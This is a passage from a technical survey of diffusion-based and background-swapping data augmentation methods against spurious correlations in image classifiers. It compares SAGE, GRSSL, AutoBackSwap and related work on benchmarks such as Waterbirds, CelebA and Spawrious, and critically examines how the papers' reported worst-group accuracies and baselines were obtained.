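Most of these papers use CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits, along with Waterbirds. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men.

Replacing the background does not help here because the spurious feature and the feature that defines the class both belong to the person, often in neighboring pixels. To make a blond man from a blond woman, an editor would have to replace the face and keep the hair. To make one from a dark-haired man, it would have to recolor the hair and keep the face. DDB makes the second edit, which is easier, treating the hair as it treats the bird in bird images.

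Hair is much harder to outline than a bird. Some people are bald or wear hats, and LangSAM sometimes included the face in the mask, so Stable Diffusion redrew the face too. Hair length and waviness are also correlated with blondness in this dataset. Repainting a man's short hair as blond helps with this too, because it adds short blond hair to the training set.

The groups also have a different structure. The non-blond class contains 71,629 women and 66,874 men, so it has no real minority group for the low-loss rule to find. Of the 12,000 non-blond portraits the rule selected, 5,125 came from the group that Parast and colleagues count as the minority.

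ASPIRE has a more basic problem with CelebA. It correctly identifies "woman, lady" as the spurious feature for blond hair, but removing the woman from a portrait also removes her hair. The classifier would then stop predicting "blond" even if it did not use gender. Ghosh and colleagues mention that ASPIRE swaps people's genders on CelebA, but none of the steps they describe does that.

### SAGE: generating from small clusters

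*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) needs no captions, masks or group labels. It assumes that a pretrained network represents photographs with the same spurious feature similarly. If so, a rare combination should show up as a small cluster of images.

1. Turn each training image into a vector with CLIP, and cluster the vectors separately within each class. The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, chooses the number of clusters itself.
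2. Give each cluster a new word. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts of the form "a photo of [class], [cluster word]", learning the words along with a small set of extra weights.
3. Merge clusters of the same class whose words have become very similar. Otherwise one kind of picture, split by chance into several small clusters, would count as rare several times over.
4. Generate as many images as the training set holds, drawing small clusters more often, and train a classifier with ERM on the real and generated images together.
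5. Generate a second, small set with the same number of images for every merged cluster, and use it for DFR in place of a group-labelled validation set.

In step 4, the probability of drawing the word $t_k$, which belongs to the merged cluster $G$, is

$$P(t_k) = \frac{1}{|G|}\cdot\frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'} 1/N(G')}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of words in $G$ and $N(G)$ is the number of training images in it. The generator therefore draws ten pictures like those in a cluster of 25 images for every one like those in a cluster of 250.

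Luo and colleagues measure how well the clusters match the groups using purity, the share of images that have the most common spurious feature in their cluster. On the training and validation images combined, purity was 93.7% on Waterbirds, 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift. Purity can be high even when clusters ignore the spurious feature, because most birds, for example, already have the matching background. Based on the group sizes, such clusters would score about 86%, 58% and 63%. The clusters therefore separate images by gender almost perfectly in CelebA, but by background only partly in Waterbirds and not much in MetaShift. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a small cluster may also reflect an unusual pose or lighting.

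The full method reached 89.5% WGA on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. Among methods that use no group labels at all, the best earlier results were 88.7%, 78.0% and 73.5%. Their ablations show where the gain comes from:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, real images only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| + images from unmodified Stable Diffusion | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
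| + SAGE images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real images, then DFR on the generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| SAGE images and DFR on the generated set | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Real images, then DFR on labelled real images | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly all of the gain comes from refitting the last layer on a few hundred generated images. Thousands of generated training images add 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CelebA. This fits the argument for FFR. A classifier can tell real images from generated ones in the mixed training set and treat them differently, but it can't exploit that difference in the DFR set, where every image is generated.

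The last row understates DFR's performance because Luo and colleagues ran it once, without the original method's repeated sampling and penalty. Published results for the full version are 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. So the generated set is a decent substitute for labelled validation images, but probably no better than them on these two datasets.

The size of the generated set also matters a lot. On Waterbirds, DFR reached a WGA of 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% with 8, 12 and 16 images per cluster. On MetaShift, the three sizes tried gave 62.6%, 68.5% and 73.4%. The table shows the best result for each dataset. Picking the best size this way requires group labels to measure WGA, and Luo and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

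SAGE generates whole pictures instead of editing photographs, so it needs no mask and works on hair and gender as well as backgrounds. Because it generates the bird and its surroundings together, the light matches and there are no traces of an outline. It can also vary the pose and the scene together, whereas DDB is limited to the photographs it starts from.

An inpainting method that protects the real bird keeps the label fairly safe. SAGE generates the whole image, so its label depends on whether the generator draws a convincing waterbird when prompted for one, and no filter checks this. DDB lost 1.7 points on Waterbirds without its filter, so adding one to SAGE might help a little.

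The clustering also limits what SAGE can generate. SAGE clusters each class separately, so it can form a cluster of waterbirds on land only if the training set contains such images. On the fully correlated split, it would therefore have no word for that combination. DDB could still paint a waterbird into a forest, although it would have to learn its class words from birds on their usual backgrounds. Neither paper reports results on this split.

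## Replacing backgrounds with and without diffusion: GRSSL and AutoBackSwap

DDB and SAGE generate the bird itself, so a label is correct only if the generated bird matches it. Two methods from the summer of 2026 keep the photographed bird and replace its background. GRSSL, from Yadav and colleagues, generates the new background with a diffusion model. AutoBackSwap, from Roder and Schweighofer, takes it from another training photograph, without a diffusion model. Neither team tested the other's method, but their ablations and older work on background swapping give a fair idea of how much diffusion contributes.

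### GRSSL: four painted backgrounds per photograph

GRSSL edits each training image as follows:

1. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the bird. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) turns the box into a pixel-level mask.
2. FLUX.1 Fill repaints everything outside the mask four times, with prompts for an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor.
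3. The program pastes the original bird back over the result, using a slightly shrunken mask with blurred edges.
4. Grounding DINO checks the new image, and the program discards it if the detector no longer finds the object.

Step 3 restores detail that the decoder changed, and the shrunken mask trims any rim of the old background. Step 4 probably matters less, since the bird is nearly always still there after pasting. Step 4 also wouldn't catch a second bird of the wrong type painted into the scene, though prompts that describe only scenery make this less likely.

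Every bird gets two water scenes and two land scenes, so the background says much less about the class. Yadav and colleagues list 23,780 images after generation, sorted by the background of the source photograph. Sorting them by the painted background instead gives these groups:

| Group | Original images | Original and painted images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 10,862 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 7,548 |
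| Waterbird on land | 56 | 2,204 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,018 | 3,166 |

The background now matches the bird in 59% of images, down from 95%. (The 1,018 is the same miscount as in DDB's supplement.)

Yadav and colleagues argue that simply adding these images to the training set leaves the network free to go on encoding the background. They therefore start with a contrastive step, which uses no class labels. Each batch contains two painted versions, $u$ and $v$, of every bird in it. The network turns each image into a vector $z$, and the loss for version $u$ of bird $i$ is

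$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_i^{u}, z_i^{v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n}\exp\big(\cos(z_i^{u}, z_n)/\tau\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and $\tau = 0.2$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the two versions of a bird get similar vectors and other birds get different ones. A network that encodes "forest" has a high loss because it gives a duck in a forest a different vector from the same duck on a lake, and a similar vector to every other bird in a forest. However, a third of the possible pairs show two water scenes or two land scenes, and these pairs don't train the network to ignore whether the background is water or land.

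After ten epochs of contrastive training, the network trains on the class labels for six more. The first two of these six epochs weight the four groups equally, and the other four use GroupDRO. The early layers learn at a tenth of the last layer's rate, which protects what they learned during contrastive training.

### Where GRSSL's accuracy comes from

Yadav and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies. Their NICO++ data contains images of foxes and wolves, and the test images show the animals in autumn scenes and dim light, which do not appear in the training images.

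| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| DaC | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| DDB | 88.4% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| GRSSL | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds, GRSSL, DaC and DFR are effectively tied, since results vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. DFR needs no new images. On NICO++, GRSSL leads DFR by 0.1 points, with a spread of almost 4 points. GRSSL's clearest lead is on MetaShift, but the DDB figure in that comparison is 3 points below the 81.2% that DDB's developers reported.

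The ablations on Waterbirds also suggest that the painted images did little by themselves. Without the contrastive step, WGA fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% listed for GroupDRO on the original photographs. Removing the two warm-up epochs lowered WGA to 87.7%, and using one learning rate for all layers lowered it to 85.8%. These fine-tuning details therefore mattered more than the contrastive step, but Yadav and colleagues did not try the same fine-tuning without painted images.

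A more useful control would run the contrastive step on birds pasted onto other training backgrounds. If that worked as well, the gain would come from comparing the same bird on different backgrounds, and FLUX would be a compute-heavy way to supply them, since it takes 20 denoising steps for each of about 19,000 pictures at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

GRSSL also needs group labels in training and validation, and its prompts name water and land, so the user has to know the spurious feature. Most of this information would be enough to run DFR. The case for painting backgrounds should be stronger on the fully correlated split, where the prompts would supply the missing groups and DFR would have no data from those groups to fit on. Yadav and colleagues tested only the standard split.

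### Swapping backgrounds before 2026

Replacing backgrounds without diffusion is an older idea. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used object masks or boxes to make two extra images from each photograph. The "factual" image $x_f$ keeps the object on an altered background, and its label stays the same. The "counterfactual" image $x_{cf}$ keeps the background and fills in the area where the object was, and the network learns *not* to predict the original class $y$. The total loss is

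$$L = \ell(x, y) + \ell(x_f, y) - \log\big(1 - p_y(x_{cf})\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $p_y$ is the probability given to class $y$.

The choice of filling mattered a lot for the counterfactual images. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds test images with mismatched backgrounds, averaged over both kinds of bird, so it isn't WGA.

| Filling for the removed bird | Accuracy on mismatched birds |
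|---|---|
| No extra images | 76.1% |
| Shuffled pixels | 71.7% |
| Random noise | 73.2% |
| Tiles of the background | 81.6% |
| Plain grey | 81.9% |
| Inpainting by a GAN | 85.6% |

A GAN (generative adversarial network) is an older kind of image generator that works in a single pass. Two of the artificial fillings gave worse results than using no extra images. One plausible reason is that the classifier can learn to recognize a scrambled patch and change its answer only when it sees one, which doesn't help with ordinary pictures. A realistic filling gives it less to recognize. Combining the GAN's counterfactual images with factual images on noise backgrounds gave the best result from extra images alone, 89.6%.

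Chang and colleagues found much smaller gains on real photographs, taken by wildlife cameras at locations absent from training. They measured the area under the curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Swapping in backgrounds from other classes raised it from 70.2 to 70.8, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. The best combination, which included a penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the object's box, reached 74.0.

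*Decompose-and-Compose* (DaC; Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) derives its masks from the classifier, so no one has to draw them. A heatmap method scores how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. DaC then hides the lowest-scoring pixels in steps of 20% and picks the point at which the loss starts to climb. The pixels still visible at that point are the part of the image the classifier relies on.

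DaC then picks two training images of different classes on which the classifier has a low loss, because these mostly come from majority groups. With images $x$ and $x'$, masks $m$ and $m'$ and the batch's average colour $b$, the new image is

$$\hat{x} = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot(1-m')\odot x' + (1-m)\odot m' \odot b$$

This method puts the first bird on the second bird's background and fills what remains of the hole left by the second bird with a flat colour. It gives the new image the first bird's label and retrains only the classifier's last layer. It matches DFR on Waterbirds without a diffusion model, an inpainting model or group labels in training.

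However, the heatmap may highlight the background instead of the object, in which case the masks need to be inverted. In the supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose*, the uninverted masks gave 88.4% WGA on Waterbirds validation images, compared with 22.6% for the inverted masks. On an artificial dataset that joins photographs of vehicles to handwritten digits, the inverted masks did better, with 89.2% against 19.6%. Noohdani and colleagues choose between the two by checking WGA on validation images, but a fully correlated dataset would have no minority images to check.

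### AutoBackSwap

AutoBackSwap replaces the heatmap with a small amount of human labelling:

1. A person marks the bird on a 16 × 16 grid in 287 Waterbirds training images. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these images which squares contain bird, and then marks the rest of the training set.
3. The program cuts out every bird, and AOT-GAN fills the holes to produce a full set of empty backgrounds.
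4. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts a bird at random and pastes it onto a random background. The bird's label applies to the result.

The program uses a strict threshold when cutting out the bird, so that the cutout includes little water, and a generous one when removing the bird from its background. The classifier trains only on the pasted images, with plain ERM.

Roder and Schweighofer ran all methods on the standard split and on a version without the 240 minority images. The table gives WGA for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), averaged over five runs.

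| Method | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, no minority images | ViT, standard | ViT, no minority images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| ERM, heavy plain augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% | 66.0% | 19.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

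Without the minority images, AutoBackSwap lost less than a point with the ResNet and one point with the ViT. We should expect this, because pasting can create as many birds on mismatched backgrounds as the method needs. Chang and colleagues' method did worse even though it had exact outlines for every bird, perhaps because it also trains on the original photographs, in which the background predicts the class perfectly.

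Early stopping used ordinary validation accuracy, but Roder and Schweighofer also looked at WGA when choosing learning rates and similar settings. They chose these settings on the standard split and reused them on the other, so minority images still indirectly influenced the second result. The same applies to the baselines. They did no new tuning for the ViT results, which may explain some of the weak baselines there.

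### Infilling, sampling and masks

The most informative ablation compares ways of filling the holes left by the birds. AOT-GAN gave the best results, but scrambled pixels, scrambled patches and the average colour of the background each came within about 2 points of its WGA and 1 point of its accuracy. A constant grey and random noise did worst.

This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' results, where the filling changed accuracy by 14 points, but the methods use the filled area differently. In AutoBackSwap, a new bird covers part of it, and the remaining flaws appear behind both waterbirds and landbirds, so they don't help predict the class. In the counterfactual images, the filled area replaces the object and nothing covers it.

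If even a scrambled patch is nearly good enough, a diffusion model can't add much by filling the hole better. Roder and Schweighofer therefore chose the GAN, since diffusion models often produce slightly better-looking images but need dozens of steps for each one. This is little evidence of how much diffusion helps when painting entirely new scenes, as GRSSL does, whereas AutoBackSwap can only use backgrounds that occur in the training set.

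How the backgrounds are chosen also matters little. Ideally, half would show water, but ensuring this requires background labels. AutoBackSwap instead picks a class at random and then a background from that class. On the standard split, 5% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds are on water, so almost exactly half of the chosen backgrounds show water. Drawing from all backgrounds equally gives water only about a quarter of the time, yet its WGA was close to that of the class-based rule, with 93.1% against 93.0% on the standard split and 91.7% against 92.2% without minority images. The background only has to be unrelated to the bird, and the balance between water and land seems secondary.

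Errors in the masks matter more, at least when they leave out parts of the bird. Roder and Schweighofer trained the detector on labels that marked a square as bird if it contained at least one bird pixel. This left a rim of water around the bird, but WGA fell only slightly. It fell sharply when they marked only squares fully covered by bird. Those labels cut off bills and legs, and they probably also leave pieces of the old bird in the background. Coarser grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 squares also lowered WGA substantially.

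### Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles

Waterbirds favours background swapping because its test images are pasted too, so a benchmark with no pasted images is a better check. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used a captioning model to discard pictures without a dog. The benchmark has two kinds of task:

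- **One-to-one.** In training, each breed appears mostly on its own background (97% of the time in one half of the data and 87% in the other). The remaining pictures use a background that all the breeds share. In the test, each breed appears on a different background.
- **Many-to-many.** Two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two others. In the test, the pairs swap backgrounds. The background thus narrows the choice to two breeds but can't decide between them, so the network has to learn something about dogs.

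Each kind has an easy, a medium and a hard version. Lynch and colleagues set the levels by how poorly ERM performed, and gave no theoretical reason for the differences.

Spurious Vehicles, which Roder and Schweighofer made with FLUX.1-schnell, uses the many-to-many design. Its 4,096 images show four types of vehicle in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA). CLIP and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, were not trained on these tasks.

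| Method | One-to-one easy | One-to-one medium | One-to-one hard | Many-to-many easy | Many-to-many medium | Many-to-many hard | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 34.5% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| ERM, heavy plain augmentation | 31.6% | 11.3% | 25.9% | 50.9% | 28.5% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| GroupDRO | 91.9% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 4.8% |
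| Chang and colleagues' method | 93.3% | 70.4% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 78.0% | 64.3% | 87.2% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.6% | 90.3% | 79.6% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 79.9% | – |
| Qwen3-VL, zero-shot | 72.8% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 73.8% | – |

AutoBackSwap beat ERM by 10 to 38 points on five of the six Spawrious tasks, so its success on Waterbirds doesn't come only from training and testing on pasted images. However, all Spawrious pictures come from one generator, so it's unclear how far the result carries over to real photographs.

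On the easy one-to-one task, AutoBackSwap scored slightly below ERM and well below GroupDRO. This is surprising because Roder and Schweighofer tuned all their methods on this task. The shared background already weakens the correlation, so swapping backgrounds helps less, and the coarse masks still lose some detail. On the hard many-to-many task, Chang and colleagues' method scored 2.4 points higher, but AutoBackSwap's results varied by 6.6 points between runs.

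In the medium one-to-one task, the test corgis stand in snow, but no training picture shows snow, according to Lynch and colleagues' list of backgrounds. AutoBackSwap therefore has no snowy background to paste a corgi onto. A diffusion model could paint one from a prompt, so this task would be a good place to compare GRSSL's approach with swapping.

Every method without object masks failed on Spurious Vehicles. ERM's overall accuracy was 37.9%. With heavy augmentation it was 11.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the backgrounds were misleading the classifier. AutoBackSwap and Chang and colleagues' method performed equally well. Giving AutoBackSwap full pixel-level masks instead of its own detector raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%, about as much as better infilling did.

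### When heavy augmentation makes things worse

The heavy mixture of Mixup, CutMix and colour changes lowered WGA by 22 to 58 points on Spawrious, far more than on Waterbirds. It didn't clearly hurt the ViT on Waterbirds, where the differences from ERM were within the spread between runs, so the harm depends on the network as well as the data.

Other experiments also give mixed results. *Corner Cases* (2025) compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a similar recipe (AutoAugment, random erasing, Mixup and CutMix) to one trained without augmentation. The augmented model did better on three groups of test images and worse on the fourth at every object size. Judging by its label, CoR, the fourth group has the object in a corner on a random background, the combination furthest from ordinary photographs. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Mixup alone barely changed accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds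 (76.7%, against 76.1% without it).

Augmentation can help when it disturbs the spurious feature. In an experiment in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022), training pictures of cats and dogs carried an artificial mark whose position indicated the class. Randomly shifting the mark improved test accuracy even when its positions for the two classes did not overlap, because the mark became harder to learn. A background such as a lake that fills half the picture is much harder to disturb than a small mark.

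### Zero-shot models and pre-training on pasted birds

A model that never sees the skewed training set can't learn its correlation, but it may have learned a similar one elsewhere. On Waterbirds, CLIP reached only 31.5% WGA. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% even when prompted to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction. On Spawrious, CLIP beat every trained method on three of the six tasks. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures on the internet and the lack of strong links between breeds and places. CLIP may also benefit because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP text encoder, as Malik and colleagues suspected in their tests.

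CLIP's score also depends on the version. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured 51.3% on Waterbirds with a much smaller CLIP model and prompts averaged over 40 templates. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, scored 50.9%.

Zaazou and Thomas then made both encoders less sensitive to the background, using pasted composites instead of generated images. They cut birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto random scenes from Places. For each bird, they averaged the frozen encoder's vectors over ten different backgrounds. The average keeps what the pictures share, which is the bird. They call it an anchor $a$, and trained the encoder $f$ to minimize

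$$L = 1 - \cos\big(f(\hat{x}),\, a\big)$$

for the same bird on new backgrounds $\hat{x}$. This serves the same purpose as GRSSL's contrastive step, and it needs no diffusion model.

With a new last layer trained on fully correlated Waterbirds, the adapted CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders reached 91.8% and 92.7% WGA, compared with 24.5% and 21.9% for the unadapted encoders. However, the groups missing from that training set did appear in pre-training, because the random scenes put waterbirds on land. Zaazou and Thomas excluded all CUB photographs that Waterbirds uses for validation or testing.

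GRSSL also includes a control trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels, which reached 71.4% and 76.8%. The paper presents this as evidence that the anchors matter, not just the extra data. However, the control also had a new last layer fitted to the fully correlated images, which may have made the model rely on the background again. AutoBackSwap also trains with ordinary labels on pasted birds but skips that step, and it reaches 92.2%, though with a different network.

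Another of their ablations shows that high WGA on composite images of pasted birds does not guarantee high WGA on real photographs. When they replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, WGA was still 90.2% on synthetic test images but fell as low as 11.7% on real photographs. The full method raised WGA on real photographs of two pairs of similar bird species by more than 10 points over the unadapted encoders, but it also made the encoders worse at recognizing scenes.

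### When the spurious feature is part of the object

All these methods assume that the spurious feature lies outside the object's mask, as Chang and colleagues state. The advantage is that the user doesn't need to know which part of the background is misleading, because swapping the background removes the link with water, boats and reeds at once. GRSSL loses some of this advantage because its prompts name the backgrounds.

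Editing the background can't remove a spurious correlation in the foreground. If most waterbirds in a training set were white, most would still be white after editing. The standard example is CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender, and Zaazou and Thomas say their method wouldn't work on it. Chang and colleagues suggest changing the feature directly, for example by randomizing colours, but then the user has to know which feature is spurious.

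In real data, a spurious cue may be confined to the background or may also affect the foreground. The metal tokens that revealed the hospital in chest X-rays lie outside the lungs, so a program could replace them using a mask around the lungs. But a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter also brightens the lungs, and the cut-out lungs would keep that brightness on every new background.

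## Comparing the reported gains across papers

GRSSL generates new backgrounds with a diffusion model, while AutoBackSwap reuses existing ones, and both reach about 93% worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the standard Waterbirds split. To judge how much diffusion contributes, we also need the other methods' scores and each paper's baseline.

The table also includes an independent test of ALIA from *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024). They ran ALIA on their own fully correlated split, alongside their method, which repaints everything outside the object in the style of a new setting. Gains are in percentage points over ERM unless the table lists another baseline. LANCE is absent because it only tests classifiers.

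| Method | Split | Metric | Group labels used | Score | Baseline in the same paper | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO (no new images) | Standard | WGA | Training and validation | 90.5% | 60.0% | 30.5 |
| DFR (no new images) | Standard | WGA | Validation | 92.9% | 74.9% | 18.0 |
| ASPIRE | Standard | WGA | To set the number of images | 78.7% | 74.4% | 4.3 |
| DDB | Standard | WGA | Validation | 93.0% | 74.6% | 18.4 |
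| DDB, as listed for GRSSL | Standard | WGA | Validation | 88.4% | 70.8% | 17.6 |
| SAGE | Standard | WGA | None stated | 89.5% | 73.2% | 16.3 |
| GRSSL | Standard | WGA | Training and validation | 92.5% | 70.8% | 21.7 |
| AutoBackSwap (no diffusion) | Standard | WGA | To tune settings | 93.0% | 74.9% | 18.1 |
| AutoBackSwap (no diffusion) | Fully correlated, 4,555 images | WGA | To tune settings | 92.2% | 33.4% | 58.8 |
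| ALIA | Fully correlated, 1,139 images | Class-balanced accuracy | None | 71.4% | About 64%, plain augmentation | About 7 |
| ALIA, rerun for ConBias | Fully correlated, probably 1,139 | Class-balanced accuracy | None | 69.6% | 67.1% | 2.5 |
| ConBias, pasted birds | Fully correlated, probably 1,139 | Class-balanced accuracy | None | 77.9% | 67.1% | 10.8 |
| Guided adversarial prompts | Fully correlated, 1,139 images | Accuracy on a balanced set | None | 84.0% | Curve only | – |
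| ALIA, rerun for MaskMedPaint | Fully correlated, 1,000 images | Accuracy on mismatched birds | None | 25.0% | 26.4% | −1.4 |
| MaskMedPaint | Fully correlated, 1,000 images | Accuracy on mismatched birds | None | 57.1% | 26.4% | 30.7 |
| DA-Fusion | Original CUB photographs | Accuracy on Waterbirds images | None | 69.9% | 70.2% | −0.3 |

The rows for the standard split share a training set, a test set and a metric, but a fair ranking also requires equal use of group labels, so few pairs are comparable. DDB and DFR both use group labels only on the validation images, and DDB leads by 0.1 points. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, each worth 0.16 points, so that lead amounts to less than one correctly classified bird. Among the other methods without group labels, the closest to SAGE is DISC, which does not use diffusion. It scores 88.7%, or about five fewer birds classified correctly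 than SAGE.

The rows for fully correlated splits can't be ranked against each other because they come from three training sets and use four metrics. A classifier that uses only the background would score 50% on some of these metrics and 0% on others. Only rows from the same experiment can be compared, such as those for ALIA and ConBias, or ALIA and MaskMedPaint.

Raw gains also make papers with a weak baseline look better. GroupDRO gained 30.5 points and DFR 18.0, but GroupDRO's ERM network started 15 points lower. A fairer measure is the share of ERM's worst-group error that a method removes. GroupDRO removes 30.5 of 40.0 points, or 76%. DFR, DDB, GRSSL and AutoBackSwap each remove between 72% and 74%, and only two of those four use a diffusion model. SAGE removes 61% and ASPIRE 17%.

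This agreement probably reflects a ceiling. A network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on a balanced version of Waterbirds reached 91.9% WGA. A method that scores 93% on the standard split has little left to gain, so the standard split can no longer distinguish between the best methods.

### How far the baselines move

Three papers from 2026 report quite different worst-group accuracy (WGA) for the same baselines on the standard split. The figures after ± are the spread between runs.

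| Comparison made for | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRSSL | 70.8% ± 0.5 | 91.6% ± 1.3 | 92.3% ± 0.4 |
| SAGE | 73.2% ± 4.2 | 89.9% ± 0.6 | 92.9% ± 0.2 |
| AutoBackSwap | 74.9% ± 3.3 | 82.2% ± 1.6 | 90.7% ± 0.8 |

Roder and Schweighofer ran all the baselines for AutoBackSwap themselves. Luo and colleagues say they took most of theirs from the original papers, but they list GroupDRO at 89.9%, while its best score in its original paper was 90.5%.

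Yadav and colleagues don't say where their baselines come from, and one looks like a copying mistake. Their DFR row has the same average accuracy as Luo and colleagues' (93.3% ± 0.5), but its WGA of 92.3% ± 0.4 is what Luo and colleagues list for DaC. If the correct WGA is 92.9%, DFR beats GRSSL on Waterbirds without any new images.

Model selection probably explains most of GroupDRO's 9-point range. Roder and Schweighofer stopped training at the best ordinary validation accuracy, and waterbirds on land are only 133 of the 1,199 validation images. If a later checkpoint were 10 points better on this group and 2 points worse on landbirds, it would get about 13 more waterbirds right and 19 more landbirds wrong, so their rule would reject it even though its WGA would be higher. Their GroupDRO network did well on ordinary accuracy, scoring 94.8% on the test set against 93.6% for ERM. GroupDRO's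 results also depend on its settings, and ranged from 76.9% to 90.5% in its original paper.

Using group labels just to tune settings can make an even bigger difference. JTT (Just Train Twice) needs no group labels in training. It trains a second network with more weight on the images a first network got wrong. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues list it at 81.1% WGA with group labels on the validation set and 40.6% without them. LfF, a similar method, falls from 77.2% to 24.4%.

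Group weighting changes the reported average accuracy, but it affects worst-group accuracy (WGA) only if that average is used to choose the checkpoint. In the Waterbirds dataset, images of waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight in an average that uses training-set proportions and 11.1% in ordinary test accuracy.

Most claimed margins are much smaller than these ranges. GRSSL leads DaC by 0.1 points, and SAGE leads DISC by 0.8. AutoBackSwap's 2.3-point lead over DFR is more reliable because both ran under the same protocol, but it nearly disappears when DFR's published 92.9% is used instead. DDB's score is also 4.6 points lower in the GRSSL comparison than in DDB's own paper. The exception is AutoBackSwap's 77-point lead over DFR without minority images, which would remain large whichever baseline result was used.

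### Independent tests of diffusion edits

Jin and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, on 770 landbirds on land and 230 waterbirds on water. Three quarters of their mismatched test images are waterbirds on land. They ran the same methods on wildlife photographs and on pictures of skin lesions, where every melanoma in training appears next to a ruler and no benign lesion does. The mismatched test images reverse this.

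MaskMedPaint fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the classes and on about 100 unlabelled images from the new setting with the objects removed, then repaints the training backgrounds in that style. LADS, an earlier method by Dunlap and others, shifts each training image's CLIP vector towards a written description of the new setting, without generating new images.

| Training images | Waterbirds, matching | Waterbirds, mismatched | Wildlife, grey to colour | Wildlife, night to day | Skin lesions, mismatched |
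|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 91.6% | 26.4% | 28.6% | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| CutMix | 92.8% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 19.9% | 14.7% |
| Mixup | 91.8% | 32.0% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Object only, rest blanked out | 75.0% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 17.4% | 38.5% |
| ALIA | 93.9% | 25.0% | 25.4% | 15.5% | 10.6% |
| LADS | 96.7% | 73.2% | 50.8% | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| MaskMedPaint | 91.9% | 57.1% | 39.9% | 33.3% | 34.4% |

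ALIA scored below the unaugmented classifier in all four tests of a new setting. The confidence intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that ALIA hurt performance, but the tests show no sign of the gain Dunlap and colleagues reported. CutMix and Mixup did no better on Waterbirds once we allow for the same uncertainty.

The test may be unfair to ALIA. Jin and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 1.5 for every diffusion method, with edit strengths from 0.5 to 1.0. If they made ALIA's edits with SDEdit, we should expect those edits to fail, because Dunlap and colleagues had to abandon SDEdit on these small birds. MaskMedPaint also had an advantage because its 100 unlabelled Waterbirds images came from the two missing groups.

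LADS had the best result on mismatched Waterbirds, 16 points above MaskMedPaint, without generating any images. Its lead may come from CLIP's features, which the DenseNet classifiers did not use.

Other reruns of ALIA gave mixed results. It did worse than RandAugment in the ConBias experiments but helped on the biased aircraft photographs that Michaeli and Fried tested. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era*, from January 2024, still reports ALIA's uncorrected result on CUB, where it beat every method except adding real photographs. Dunlap and colleagues had corrected that result three months earlier.

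The evidence on DA-Fusion is clearer. Li, Shi and colleagues reproduced its gains with a handful of photographs per class, but two other teams found no gain on complete datasets.

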